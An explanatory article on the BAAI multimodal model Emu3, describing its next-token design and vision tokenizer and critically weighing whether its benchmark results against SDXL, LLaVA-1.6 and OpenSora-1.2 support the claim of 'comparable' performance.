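# Emu3's results against specialized image, video and vision-language models

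## How Emu3 works and what specialized models are

Emu3 is an AI model that reads and produces text, images and video. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), an independent research institute, built it around a single method, next-token prediction, which language models such as ChatGPT use to write text. Most image and video systems use other methods and do only one kind of task. BAAI's researchers described Emu3 in a preprint in September 2024, and Nature published a paper on it in January 2026. The journal's editors reportedly called Emu3's performance comparable to that of specialized approaches.

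A specialized model here is one designed for one kind of task. The preprint *Emu3* (Wang, Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compares Emu3 with one open-source model for each of three tasks: SDXL for making images, LLaVA-1.6 for answering questions about images, and OpenSora-1.2 for making video.

### Tokens and next-token prediction

A token is one item from a fixed list of symbols. In a language model, it stands for a word or part of a word. In Emu3, it can also stand for a small patch of an image or video, so a caption and the picture it describes can be written as one sequence of tokens.

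Next-token prediction means training a model to predict each token in such a string from those before it. At every position the model outputs a probability for each item on the list, and training adjusts the model so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. In symbols, the model breaks the probability of a whole sequence into a product of small predictions:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

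The software generates new output by drawing one token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the string and running the model again. For an image, the string begins with the user's description, and the drawn tokens are patches, row after row. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chairman, likened this to a word-chain game played with "digital building blocks", according to Jin (2026) in *Guangming Daily*. For the image tests in the preprint, the BAAI team let the software draw from the 16,384 most likely tokens at each step, which is a fairly loose limit.

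### Diffusion models and encoder-based models

SDXL and OpenSora-1.2 are diffusion models, which generate images or video from random noise. Their developers add noise to real pictures and train a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network many times. Huang, in an interview published in English as Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, compares this process to running the spread of ink in water backwards. Diffusion models form all parts of the picture together, whereas Emu3 finishes one patch before it moves to the next and does not go back.

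*SDXL* (2023) introduced SDXL, the flagship of the Stable Diffusion family at the time of the comparison. SDXL is a latent diffusion model. *DLSF* (2025), a later paper on image synthesis, describes it as removing noise from a compressed version of the image, which takes far less computation than working on pixels. Diffusion models of this kind also need a separate, pretrained network to turn the user's words into numbers that steer the process. In SDXL, that network comes from CLIP, a model that learned to match captions with pictures from a very large set of image–text pairs.

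OpenSora-1.2 uses diffusion to generate video. It is fairly small, with 1.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). *The Dawn of Video Generation* (2024) reports that it was trained on 30 million items, or 80,000 hours. The project's own paper, *Open-Sora* (2024), reports that it can generate up to 16 seconds of video at up to 720p resolution.

LLaVA-1.6 answers questions about images in text, which SDXL cannot do, but it cannot generate images. It is an encoder-based model, which joins a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model. The encoder, again from CLIP, converts an image into a set of numerical descriptions, and the language model processes these with the user's question to generate a reply. The version in the preprint uses Vicuna-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The announcement *LLaVA-NeXT* (January 2024) lists inputs of up to 672×672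 pixels, four times as many pixels as the previous version accepted.

Borrowing parts in this way gives an encoder-based model a head start. LLaVA's developers noted in May 2024 that both of its modules already hold a great deal of knowledge from their own large training runs. Emu3 is an encoder-free model, meaning it has no pretrained image encoder. It doesn't use a pretrained language model either, so its main network starts with none of this knowledge.

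Huang concedes that a purpose-built design can work quite well on a single problem. The case for a single method is partly about engineering. Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's director, said a single method could bring the infrastructure for training and running such models onto one technical path (Du, 2024, *Beijing Academy of AI unveils next-gen multimodal model Emu3*).

### Emu3's vision tokenizer

The main network in Emu3 works only with tokens. A separate network, the vision tokenizer, turns images and video into tokens and turns generated tokens back into pixels. The BAAI team built the tokenizer from SBER-MoVQGAN, an existing image tokenizer, and added layers that work across time so it could also compress video.

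The tokenizer's encoder shrinks a picture by a factor of 8 in both height and width, producing a grid of short lists of numbers, one for roughly each 8×8 block of pixels. The tokenizer then matches each list to the closest of 32,768 standard entries in a codebook and keeps only that entry's number, which is the token. The decoder rebuilds the picture from the grid of tokens. With video, the tokenizer also merges every four frames into one grid, so four frames use as many tokens as one still image.

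An 8×8 block of ordinary color pixels takes 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 bytes, or 1,536 bits. Choosing one of 32,768 entries takes 15 bits, because 2¹⁵ = 32,768. This compression therefore shrinks a still image about a hundredfold and a video about four hundredfold.

The tokenizer loses some detail when it converts images and video to codes and back. The BAAI team trained it to keep pixel errors small, to match the originals as measured by an image-recognition network, to produce output that a second network cannot distinguish from real footage, and to keep the encoder's numbers close to the codebook entries. They then ran 3,172 stock videos through it and back. At 512×512, the rebuilt frames scored 22.69 decibels on PSNR, a standard measure of pixel error, which corresponds to a typical error of about 19 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255. At 720×720, the score was 24.30, or about 16 levels. This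 loss affects everything Emu3 does with pictures, because the main network receives only the codes. It cannot read small print that the tokenizer has blurred, and the pictures it generates can be no sharper than the decoder allows unless another program sharpens them later.

The token count follows from the compression. A 512×512 image gives a grid of 512/8 = 64 by 64, or 4,096 tokens. Five seconds of video at 24 frames a second, which is the length Emu3 generates natively, is 120 frames. Merged in fours, these make 30 grids:

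30 × 4,096 = 122,880 tokens

Emu3 can handle a sequence of up to 131,072 tokens, its context length, so the clip fits and leaves 8,192 tokens for the description and formatting. Six seconds of video at the same size would need 147,456 tokens, which exceeds the limit. To make longer clips, the model continues from the end of what it has already made, and the earliest frames drop out of the sequence.

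### The transformer and its input

Emu3's main network is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with 8 billion parameters in 32 layers. Its prediction at each position can draw on every earlier position. The network is slightly larger than the language model inside LLaVA-1.6 and about seven times the size of OpenSora-1.2.

BAAI built Emu3 on the architecture of Llama-2, a language model from Meta, and the main change was a larger vocabulary that covers image patches. Of its 184,622 entries, 32,768 are vision codes and the other 151,854 are for text in many languages and formatting marks. The network's 32 attention heads, the units that draw on earlier tokens, share 8 sets of stored information instead of keeping one set each. This cuts the memory needed for that information to a quarter, which helps with long videos.

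A training example is laid out like a short document. It opens with a start marker and the caption, followed by a marker for visual input and a line of plain text giving the resolution and, for videos, the frame rate and duration. Another marker precedes the vision tokens, and two more close the visual part and the document. Extra marks within the vision tokens show where each row of patches and each frame ends, since a flat string would not otherwise indicate the picture's width. In the five-second clip, one mark for each of 64 rows in 30 grids, plus one for each grid, would add 1,950 tokens, still within the limit.

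When a caption comes before its image in the training data, Emu3 learns to generate the image from the text by predicting the next token. For part of the data, the BAAI team put the caption after the image, so the model learns to describe the image instead. The same training objective therefore covers both generating images and understanding them.

### Pretraining

That objective is cross-entropy, the usual loss, or penalty, for language models. For each token, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Emu3's version adds a weight:

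L = − Σ wₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where wₜ is 1 for text tokens and 0.5 for vision tokens

The BAAI team halved the weight on vision tokens to keep them from dominating training. This correction is modest, because a full-size image has 4,096 tokens and a detailed caption perhaps 100. In a plain sum over tokens, the image still counts as much as 2,048 text tokens, about 20 times as much as the caption. The large body of pure text in the training mix presumably keeps language from being overwhelmed. This text is a Chinese and English corpus that the team took from Aquila, an earlier language model.

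The images came from open web collections, in-house data and other AI systems. The team discarded images below 512×512 pixels and used a program to predict how attractive people would find the rest. Images that scored below 5.5 could still get in if they had color and little text. The team added a separate set of charts, tables and text-heavy pictures to train image understanding. For video, the team cut footage into single scenes, removed clips with too much text, almost no motion or extreme motion, and then applied a similar attractiveness test to three frames from each clip. Most of this selection favors good-looking output, which matters when people judge Emu3's pictures by eye. The captions came largely from other models.

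The team pretrained Emu3 in two stages. The first started from scratch with only text and images, using sequences of 5,120 tokens, enough for one full-size image and about a thousand tokens of text. The second added video and lengthened the sequences to 131,072 tokens. Starting with short sequences makes sense because the computation needed to relate every token to every earlier one grows with the square of the sequence length. In both stages, the team scaled images and video to an area close to 512×512 pixels. Separate rounds of further training, called post-training, then each adapted the pretrained model to one use.

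### From the preprint to Nature

The team posted *Emu3* as a preprint on 27 September 2024. BAAI announced the model's release on 21 October (CGTN, 2024) and made key technologies and models open source. The Nature article, "Multimodal learning with next-token prediction for large multimodal models", came out on 29 January 2026, Beijing time. Peking University's *PKU Publishes 6 Papers in Top Journals within 48 Hours* (2026) lists it among papers from 28 and 29 January, but some other accounts, including the introduction to Huang's interview, date it to February.

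Huang says that the team completed the work in 2024, using the initial version of Emu3, although Nature published it later. By 2025, BAAI had already released a successor, Emu3.5. Emu3 is therefore most naturally compared with systems from 2023 and 2024. SDXL dates from July 2023, LLaVA-1.6 from January 2024 and OpenSora-1.2 from June 2024. All three predate the Emu3 preprint and were well behind the systems available when Nature published the paper.

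All Emu3 scores in the comparisons below come from the preprint. The text of the Nature article is not among the sources, and its figures may differ from the preprint's after peer review. Statements about the article's contents are based on press coverage and Huang's interview.

According to that coverage, the Nature version adds mixed picture-and-text output and robot control to the preprint's three tasks. Jin describes the model producing a series of scenes with a written description for each, like a picture book. Huang says that the team turned Emu3 into a model that outputs actions as well as words and images, treating the robot's movements as another kind of token. He says it did as well as models designed specifically for robotics on a benchmark named CALVIN, but gives no score.

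*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) simulates a robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a light switch, a button and three colored blocks. It defines 34 tasks, such as opening the drawer or stacking the blocks. In the long test, the arm gets five instructions in a row in everyday language, and the usual score is the average number it completes in sequence, out of 5. In the hardest setting, the model trains in three versions of the room and is tested in a fourth it has not seen.

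*Unified Vision-Language-Action Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes UniVLA, a robot model built from the weights of Emu3's first pretraining stage. UniVLA averaged 4.63 on the CALVIN robot benchmark when its training included the test room and 4.41 when it did not. The best earlier models in the paper's comparison averaged 4.49 and 4.28, respectively. Xinlong Wang, who led the Emu3 project, is a co-author of the paper.

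These scores cannot substitute for the Nature result because the training differed. Wang and colleagues trained UniVLA further on 622,000 robot videos before teaching it to act, whereas Huang presents the lack of an additional video stage as an advantage of the Nature version. UniVLA averaged 4.61 with the video stage and 1.46 without it when trained on actions alone. But it averaged 4.42 without the video stage when it also learned to predict upcoming images while learning the robot tasks. That last figure makes Huang's account at least plausible, though it comes from a simulated desk and a different model.

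## What "comparable performance" can mean

The word "comparable" comes from a comment by Nature's editors, which the Chinese technology news outlet Zhidx quoted in Chinese in its report on the Emu3 paper. If the editors wrote in English, the English version may have been translated back from Chinese, so the exact word is weak evidence of what they meant. The Chinese *xiangdang* means roughly equal, *pimei* is closer to "rivals", and a translator could render either as "comparable".

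### Where the comment came from

A second outlet, *Guangming Daily*, also cites Nature's editors. Jin's article there says they called the work highly significant for building scalable, unified multimodal systems. That comment concerns the work's importance, and the article includes nothing from the editors about performance. Jin doesn't say where the comment appeared, and its origin remains unknown.

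The kind of text matters. It may have been a press note or a short editorial summary for readers. A press release from Nature (2006), for example, summarizes newsworthy papers and offers journalists the editor who handled a paper if they cannot reach an author. The journal's publisher also has Research Briefings, which *Spotlighting our papers* (2022) introduced as a new way of communicating papers to readers. Texts like these explain what a paper found, and their writers would normally take the performance claim from the paper itself. Nature's guidelines for News & Views articles, by contrast, ask for a critical evaluation of the research, usually in 800 to 900 words, which a one-sentence comment does not provide.

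An editors' comment is also not a finding of peer review. The publisher, Springer Nature, explains in *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions* that editors screen a paper first, then typically send it to two or three outside researchers, who assess its methods and conclusions. Publication is some evidence that the reviewers found the Emu3 comparisons defensible, but it doesn't mean that anyone at the journal reran the models.

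Summaries of the article use similar language. Geopolitechs introduces Huang's interview with the phrase "comparable to specialized state-of-the-art models", and the interviewer tells Huang that the paper describes Emu3's video generation as performing comparably to diffusion models. Peking University, where Huang is a professor, uses the phrase "rivals advanced specialized systems". The similarity suggests a common source, perhaps the article's abstract or a press note, though nothing proves it. If they do share a source, they repeat one claim and shouldn't count as independent support for it.

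In *A Conversation with BAAI's Wang Zhongyuan*, Dong (2026) reports that Wang, the institute's director, took the publication as academic recognition of BAAI's technical route. He could be right even if Emu3 trailed the specialists somewhat, because a journal can reasonably publish a paper for showing that one method works for text, images and video.

### Four claims side by side

| Who made the claim | Wording | Compared with |
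|---|---|---|
| The preprint, 2024 | "outperforms", "state-of-the-art" | Several task-specific models, including SDXL and LLaVA-1.6 |
| Nature's editors, as Zhidx reported | "comparable" | Specialized approaches |
| Huang Tiejun, in Geopolitechs | "flagship-level" | No named model |
| Zhidx, on the successor Emu3.5 | "surpasses" | Nano Banana, Google's image model |

The last claim is about a different model, but it shows how press reports can drift from a paper's wording. *Emu3.5* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes its model as "comparable to" Nano Banana, while Zhidx reported that it beat Nano Banana.

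The preprint's wording also varies. The BAAI team writes in the abstract that Emu3 surpasses LLaVA-1.6 and in the introduction that it "competes with" LLaVA-1.6, but in the section that reports the results, the team claims a lead only over other encoder-free models. For images, the team describes Emu3 as "comparable to" the best diffusion models on automatic tests and "on par with" two commercial systems, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 5.2, when people judge the pictures. For video, the team concedes that Emu3 "falls short of" the commercial models Kling and Gen-3. The word "comparable" fits much of the preprint better than the abstract's wording does, so it may not be a retreat from what the team claimed in 2024.

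Huang's "flagship-level" is less clear. The preprint applies "flagship" to SDXL, LLaVA-1.6 and OpenSora-1.2, and in one caption limits the term to open-source models. If Huang used the word the same way, "flagship-level" means that Emu3 is level with those three. Readers unfamiliar with this usage would probably think it means level with the best systems anywhere.

### Four readings

Suppose a higher score is better on some test. Let E be Emu3's underlying score, the one it would get with an unlimited supply of questions, and let R be a rival's. "Comparable" could then mean any of these:

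- Better than a named rival: E is greater than R.
- No worse than a named rival by more than a stated margin, m: E is greater than R − m.
- Within the range of the field at the time: E lies between the lowest and highest scores on a stated list of specialized models available at a stated date.
- Equal to the best specialist: E is within m of the highest score on that list, above or below.

For tests where lower is better, the signs reverse.

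The easiest claim to check is that a model beats a named rival, which is what "outperforms" means. A model that does so also meets the margin reading of "comparable" for that rival. But the rival may be weak, so the result doesn't show how the model compares with other specialists.

Scoring within the range of existing models is a low standard. If five specialized models score 50, 68, 70, 71 and 74, a new model that scores 52 is within the range but worse than four of the five. Adding one poor model to the list can lower the bottom of the range further. The date of the comparison also matters, because the field had advanced by the time Nature published the paper, and the reported comment doesn't specify a date.

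For a model that trails, the most demanding reading of "comparable" is equality with the best specialist, which is also the strict sense of "state-of-the-art". This reading needs a margin because no finite test can show that two scores are exactly equal. In ordinary use, "comparable" probably falls between the margin reading and the range reading, so the choice of margin needs some care.

### Non-inferiority

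Medical researchers have a standard method for the margin reading, called non-inferiority testing. They use it when a new treatment has some other advantage, such as being cheaper or easier to take, but may be less effective. Before the trial, they set the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept. The treatment passes if the data rule out a loss that large.

The same arithmetic applies to AI models. On an invented test of 1,000 questions, a specialist answers 610 correctly and a general model answers 600, so they score 61% and 60%. They have 555 correct answers in common. The specialist alone gets another 55 right, and the general model alone gets another 45.

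Only those 100 questions separate the models. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically move with a fresh set of questions, is about √100 = 10 questions, or 1 point. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way:

−1 ± 1.96 × 1 ≈ −3 to +1

The data are therefore compatible with a general model that is anywhere from 3 points worse to 1 point better. The model passes with a margin of 4, because the whole interval lies above −4, but fails with a margin of 2, because a loss of 3 points remains plausible. Failing means only that the test hasn't ruled out an unacceptable loss.

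Statistical significance doesn't show whether a difference is small enough to accept, yet two models are often called comparable because the difference between them is not significant. A small test makes that result more likely. With 100 questions and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −7 to +5, which includes zero, so the difference would not be significant even though the general model could be 7 points worse. With 100,000 questions, the interval would be about −1.2 to −0.8, so the general model would be significantly worse but well within a margin of 2 points.

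Published tables usually give total scores without showing which questions each model got right. A reader who knew only the 60% and the 61% would have to treat the two results as independent. The standard error would then be about 2.2 points and the interval about −5 to +3, which extends beyond even the 4-point margin. This interval accounts only for the choice of questions. Emu3 also draws its image tokens at random, so its scores on an image test would vary somewhat between runs.

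The preprint states no margin within which scores count as comparable, and its main results tables give single scores without standard errors. Anyone who sets a margin now has already seen the results and can choose one that gives the answer they want. Tying the margin to something outside the comparison would partly fix this. It could be the gap between successive generations of specialized models, so that a general model within the margin is less than a generation behind. It could also be how much performance a user would give up to run one kind of model instead of three, though this depends on the user.

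### The argument and its premises

Written out, the case for "comparable" looks like this:

1. The baselines, meaning the rival models in the tables, represent specialized models.
2. The tests measure the tasks.
3. Emu3 and the baselines took the tests under equal conditions.
4. Emu3's scores are close to the baselines' scores, or better.
5. Therefore, Emu3's performance is comparable to that of specialized models.

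If one of the premises fails, the conclusion could still be true, but the scores no longer establish it. A flawed test may understate Emu3's performance as easily as overstate it.

Whether the baselines are representative depends a lot on what "comparable performance" means. SDXL is the only baseline needed to show that Emu3 beats SDXL, but showing that Emu3 equals the best specialist requires including that specialist. The preprint's full tables go beyond the three headline rivals and include stronger commercial systems for images and video. For questions about images, every encoder-based baseline uses a language model of about the same size as Emu3. This is a sensible way to test whether next-token prediction works as well as the encoder-based approach at a given size, but without larger models it can't show whether Emu3 matches the best model available at the time. Some baselines, such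 as Chameleon and Show-o, also combine image understanding with image generation, so beating them doesn't show that Emu3 matches specialists.

The tests could fail to measure the task because most of them are stand-ins for what people want, which is a good picture or a correct answer. The preprint gives an example. The BAAI team trained a version of Emu3 further on people's preferences among its pictures, a method called direct preference optimization. People then rated the pictures higher for both looks and fit to the prompt, but most of the automatic scores got worse. The team suggests that its preference data emphasized attractiveness, which the automatic tests don't measure in the same way. That seems plausible, and it means that "good at making images" covers at least two qualities, one of which can improve while the other gets worse.

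I expect most disputes to be about whether the models were tested under equal conditions, because it's not obvious what equality requires. On two of the image tests, Emu3's main scores come from prompts that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, had first expanded. SDXL's scores aren't marked as using expanded prompts. The BAAI team argues that because Emu3 learned largely from long, machine-written captions, the tests' very short prompts don't reflect its real ability. This is a fair reason to report results with expanded prompts, but those scores measure Emu3 and GPT-4V together, and SDXL might also have gained from a prompt rewriter. DALL-E 3's score on one of these tests also used rewriting, which makes that comparison more even. The team gives results for the original prompts in an appendix.

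Training data raises a similar problem. Several of the question-answering benchmarks come with training sets, and a model trained on those images has seen material similar to the test, even if it has never seen the test questions. The preprint marks seven of Emu3's fifteen scores and five of LLaVA-1.6's as affected. Where both models' scores are marked, the advantage may roughly cancel out. Where only Emu3's is marked, a lead is weaker evidence for its architecture, though this may not matter to a user who just wants correct answers.

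Finally, a single margin for "comparable" would not suit every test, because the range of scores varies. In the video table, all fourteen models score between about 95 and 98 for background consistency, so a margin of 3 points would be far too loose, and nearly any two models would count as comparable. The same margin would be too strict for the amount of movement, where scores run from about 19 to 79.

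Averages can also hide differences between models. A model that is 10 points ahead of its rival on reading charts and 10 behind on general questions has the same average, but a user who needs only one of those skills would hardly call the two comparable. The average can also change with the choice of tests. The preprint's headline figure for image understanding averages twelve benchmarks, while its full table has fifteen.

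## Image generation scored by automatic tests

The BAAI team tested Emu3's images on four automatic benchmarks, which use other AI models for scoring. MSCOCO-30K compares generated pictures with real photographs. GenEval and T2I-CompBench check whether a picture shows what a short prompt describes, and DPG-Bench does the same for long, detailed prompts. Given the same prompts, Emu3 clearly leads SDXL only on DPG-Bench. The two are level on GenEval, and SDXL leads on two of the three T2I-CompBench measures.

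The Emu3 team generated images only with its own model and took the rivals' scores from other papers, including those that introduced GenEval, Transfusion, SD3 and DALL-E 3. This is common practice, but the settings behind copied scores vary. For example, *Emu3* lists SD3, the diffusion model that followed SDXL, at 0.74 on GenEval, but Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) got 0.70 when they ran SD3-medium for *GenEval 2*. The 0.74 may belong to a larger version of SD3. Either way, a difference of two or three points between Emu3 and a copied score is weak evidence that one model is better.

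The team generated 512×512 images with Emu3 using classifier-free guidance, a common way to make pictures follow their prompts more closely. This method computes the model's predictions with and without the prompt and multiplies the difference, here by about five. Strong guidance also tends to make a model's pictures more alike, which matters for the first test.

### MSCOCO-30K

MS COCO is a large collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. The team picked 30,000 captions at random and generated an image from each.

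The main score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, for which lower is better. An image-recognition network called Inception turns every picture into a list of 2,048 numbers, its features. The software treats the features of the real photographs as one bell-shaped cloud and those of the generated pictures as another, and measures how far apart the clouds are:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

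Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the real and generated pictures. Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, which record how much the features vary and how they vary together, and Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With only one feature, the formula becomes (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. If real photographs average 10 on that feature with a standard deviation of 4, and a model's pictures also average 10 but with a standard deviation of 1, the FID is 9, entirely because the model's pictures are too alike.

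Emu3's FID is 12.8. Of the eight models with an FID in the preprint's table, not counting a second version of Emu3, only Chameleon does worse, at 26.74. The older diffusion model SDv1.5 scores 9.93, and PixArt-alpha, also a diffusion model, scores 7.32. Transfusion, which combines next-token prediction for text with diffusion for images, scores 6.78. *Show-o* (2024) reports 9.24 for another baseline, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a sixth of Emu3's size.

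Emu3 has a worse FID than specialized models, but FID is a poor guide to which pictures people like. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) calls it a heuristic for realism and points out that it ignores the prompt. FID also depends on the reference photographs, which in COCO are largely ordinary snapshots. The BAAI team selected much of Emu3's training data for attractiveness, so good-looking output could raise the FID. Emu3-DPO, the version trained further on people's preferences, fits this explanation because its FID is worse, at 19.3, even though people rated its pictures higher.

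Two other scores use CLIP, a model that matches captions with pictures. The first measures how well each picture fits its caption, and the second measures how close it is to the real photograph. Emu3 scores 0.313 on the first and 0.689 on the second, compared with 0.310 and 0.674 for SDXL. DALL-E 3 scores slightly higher on the first, at 0.320, though that figure comes from only 4,096 pictures. In its introduction, the BAAI team lists MSCOCO-30K among the tests on which Emu3 outperforms SDXL. The table has no FID for SDXL, so the claim depends on these two small leads.

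### GenEval with the original prompts

GenEval is a stricter test of whether a model draws what the user asked for. Ghosh and colleagues used templates to write 553 short prompts for six tasks. The simplest task asks for one object. The others ask for two objects, two to four of the same object, an object in a given color, one object in a given position relative to another, or two objects in two different colors. Models often fail the last task, called color attribution, by swapping the colors.

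An object detector first outlines the objects in the picture. For counting, the software counts the outlines. For position, it compares the centers of the two objects, which must be a minimum distance apart for one to count as above or to the left of the other. For color, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with gray and uses CLIP to pick the best-fitting color name. A picture scores 1 if everything is right and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the equally weighted average of the six task scores. In a check on 1,200 images, Ghosh and colleagues found that the software agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time.

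| GenEval task | SDXL | Emu3 | Emu3, rewritten prompts | DALL-E 3, rewritten prompts | SD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Counting | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Color | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Position | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Color attribution | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
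| Overall | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

With the original prompts, Emu3 scores 0.54 and SDXL 0.55. Emu3 scores slightly lower on four tasks, the same on one, and slightly higher on the position task, where both models fail more than four times out of five.

The BAAI team generated four images per prompt. The standard error of Emu3's overall score is between 0.008 and 0.017, depending on how often the four images succeed or fail together. Emu3's score is 0.01 below SDXL's, and if SDXL's score is about as uncertain, the 95% margin of error on that difference is between 0.02 and 0.05. The scores are too uncertain to show which model is better.

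The scores come close to showing that Emu3 is at most one generation worse than SDXL. SDv2.1, the release before SDXL, scores 0.50, which is 0.05 lower than SDXL, so the margin for one generation is 0.05. The smaller error estimate is enough to put Emu3 within that margin, but the larger one is not quite. Emu3 clearly scores lower than SD3, since the gap of 0.20 is far too large to be chance.

### What the prompt rewriter changes

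Emu3's headline GenEval score in the preprint is 0.66, using prompts expanded by GPT-4V. This nearly matches DALL-E 3's 0.67, also with rewritten prompts, and is well above SDXL's 0.55 without rewriting. The BAAI team rewrote the prompts because GenEval's are short, unlike the long captions Emu3 was trained on.

Two of the six tasks, position and color attribution, account for about three quarters of the improvement. The position score rises by 0.32 (from 0.17 to 0.49) and the color attribution score by 0.24 (from 0.21 to 0.45), out of a total rise of 0.74 across all six.

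Some tasks had little room to improve, so it also helps to compare the share of errors that prompt rewriting removed. It removed 39% of the errors on position, 34% on two objects and 30% on color attribution, all of which involve two different objects. It removed only 12% on counting, and errors on single-object color rose slightly. Prompts for a single colored object are just as short as the others, and Emu3 got 19% of those pictures wrong before rewriting, so they should have improved too if brevity were the only problem. The rewriter probably helps most by spelling out which property belongs to which object and where each object goes.

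The team's argument would justify rewriting prompts for Emu3 alone only if rewriting didn't also help other models. Kamath and colleagues ran six newer models on GenEval with the original prompts and with expanded versions from the Bagel project, which develops another model for text and images.

| Model | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3 (preprint) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
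| SD3-medium | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| SD3.5-large | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Bagel | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.07 |

All six improved, and Emu3's gain is within their range. People also judged more of SD3-medium's pictures correct with the rewritten prompts (86%) than with the original ones (75%). The BAAI team is therefore right that GenEval's short prompts understate Emu3's ability, but they also understate that of its newer rivals. When both models are given rewritten prompts, SD3-medium scores about 0.13 higher than Emu3, although the two sets of rewritten prompts came from different sources.

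Kamath and colleagues didn't test SDXL with rewritten prompts, because its developers hadn't trained it on them. SDXL might gain less from rewriting than the other models, because it depends on CLIP to encode the prompt, and CLIP cuts text off after 77 tokens. But SD3 and FLUX.1-dev also use CLIP, and both improved a lot, so SDXL's score with rewritten prompts is hard to predict.

The choice of rewriter also affects the score. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested two rewriters with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 on 801 very hard prompts. PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built for rewriting prompts, raised the score only from 14.9 to 15.1 out of 100, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger general model, raised it to 33.0. The largest gain, from 6.5 to 55.8, came on prompts that involve working something out, such as a picture of 23 dice that add up to 131. GPT-5.6 Sol could presumably do the arithmetic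 before the image model started. GenEval needs no arithmetic, but a rewriter can similarly plan a layout, and the image model then gets credit for that planning.

### T2I-CompBench

T2I-CompBench tests whether a model gives the right property to the right object. Its later version, T2I-CompBench++, covers eight areas, according to *Infinity and Beyond* (2025): color, shape, texture, two kinds of spatial relation, other relations such as holding or wearing, counting, and complex scenes. The BAAI team reports only color, shape and texture, as OpenAI had done for DALL-E 3. The results therefore don't show how Emu3 would do on spatial relations, its weakest area on GenEval.

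BLIP-VQA, a model that answers questions about images, scores each image. It answers a separate question about each object, and the score is the product of the probabilities of a "yes". For a wooden spoon beside a glass jar, probabilities of 0.9 for the spoon and 0.6 for the jar would give 0.54. An image needs both properties right to score well, but it can get partial credit, unlike on GenEval. The team generated ten images per prompt.

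| Model | Color | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.637 | 0.541 | 0.564 |
| PixArt-alpha | 0.689 | 0.558 | 0.704 |
| Emu3 | 0.611 | 0.473 | 0.618 |
| Emu3, rewritten prompts | 0.791 | 0.585 | 0.742 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.811 | 0.675 | 0.807 |

Without prompt rewriting, Emu3 trails SDXL on color and shape but leads it on texture, and it trails PixArt-alpha on all three. With rewriting, it scores higher than both models, but neither of them was tested with rewritten prompts. DALL-E 3 still scores higher than Emu3 on all three, narrowly on color and by 0.09 on shape.

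Shape is Emu3's lowest score with or without rewriting, and this is also where it falls furthest behind SDXL.

### DPG-Bench

DPG-Bench should show whether Emu3 is better at following long descriptions. The BAAI team used no rewriter because the prompts are already long and detailed. Another question-answering model, mPLUG-large, checks each picture against questions about the objects in its prompt, their attributes, the relations between them and the overall scene.

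Emu3 scores 80.60 out of 100, and SDXL scores 74.65. Emu3 beats seven of the ten diffusion models in the table, though PixArt-Sigma is nearly level at 80.54. The three that score higher are DALL-E 3 (83.50), SD3-Medium (84.08) and Playground v3 (87.04). Emu3-DPO scores 81.60, which the team calls comparable to DALL-E 3.

This result supports the team's argument about short prompts. Emu3 is level with SDXL on GenEval and about six points ahead of it when the prompts are long. Part of that lead may come from CLIP's 77-token limit, since SDXL can't follow instructions that CLIP has cut off, but it is still an advantage for users with long prompts.

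Emu3 also comes closer to the stronger diffusion models on DPG-Bench than on GenEval. On DPG-Bench, it scores 3.5 points below SD3-Medium, a little over a third of the 9.4-point gap between SDXL and SD3-Medium. On GenEval with the original prompts, it trails SD3 by about as much as SDXL does. Emu3 does especially well on DPG-Bench's relations between objects, scoring 90.22 against 80.70 for SD3-Medium and 90.58 for DALL-E 3. This is hard to reconcile with its 0.17 for position on GenEval, unless relations are much easier to get right when the prompt describes the whole scene.

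Of the four tests, DPG-Bench is arguably the best measure of how well Emu3 handles the kind of text it was trained on. "Comparable" is a reasonable description of its results here against DALL-E 3 and SD3-Medium, but understates its lead over SDXL. Playground v3, which was new when the preprint came out, scores more than six points higher than Emu3.

### Later scores for Emu3

Later papers report different GenEval scores for Emu3. *UniGen* (2025) and *NextFlow* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) list 0.54, the score without rewriting, while *Show-o2* (2025) lists 0.66, the score with rewriting. *NextFlow* also marks which of the other models had a rewriter. Emu3 is therefore either just below SDXL or well above it, depending on the table.

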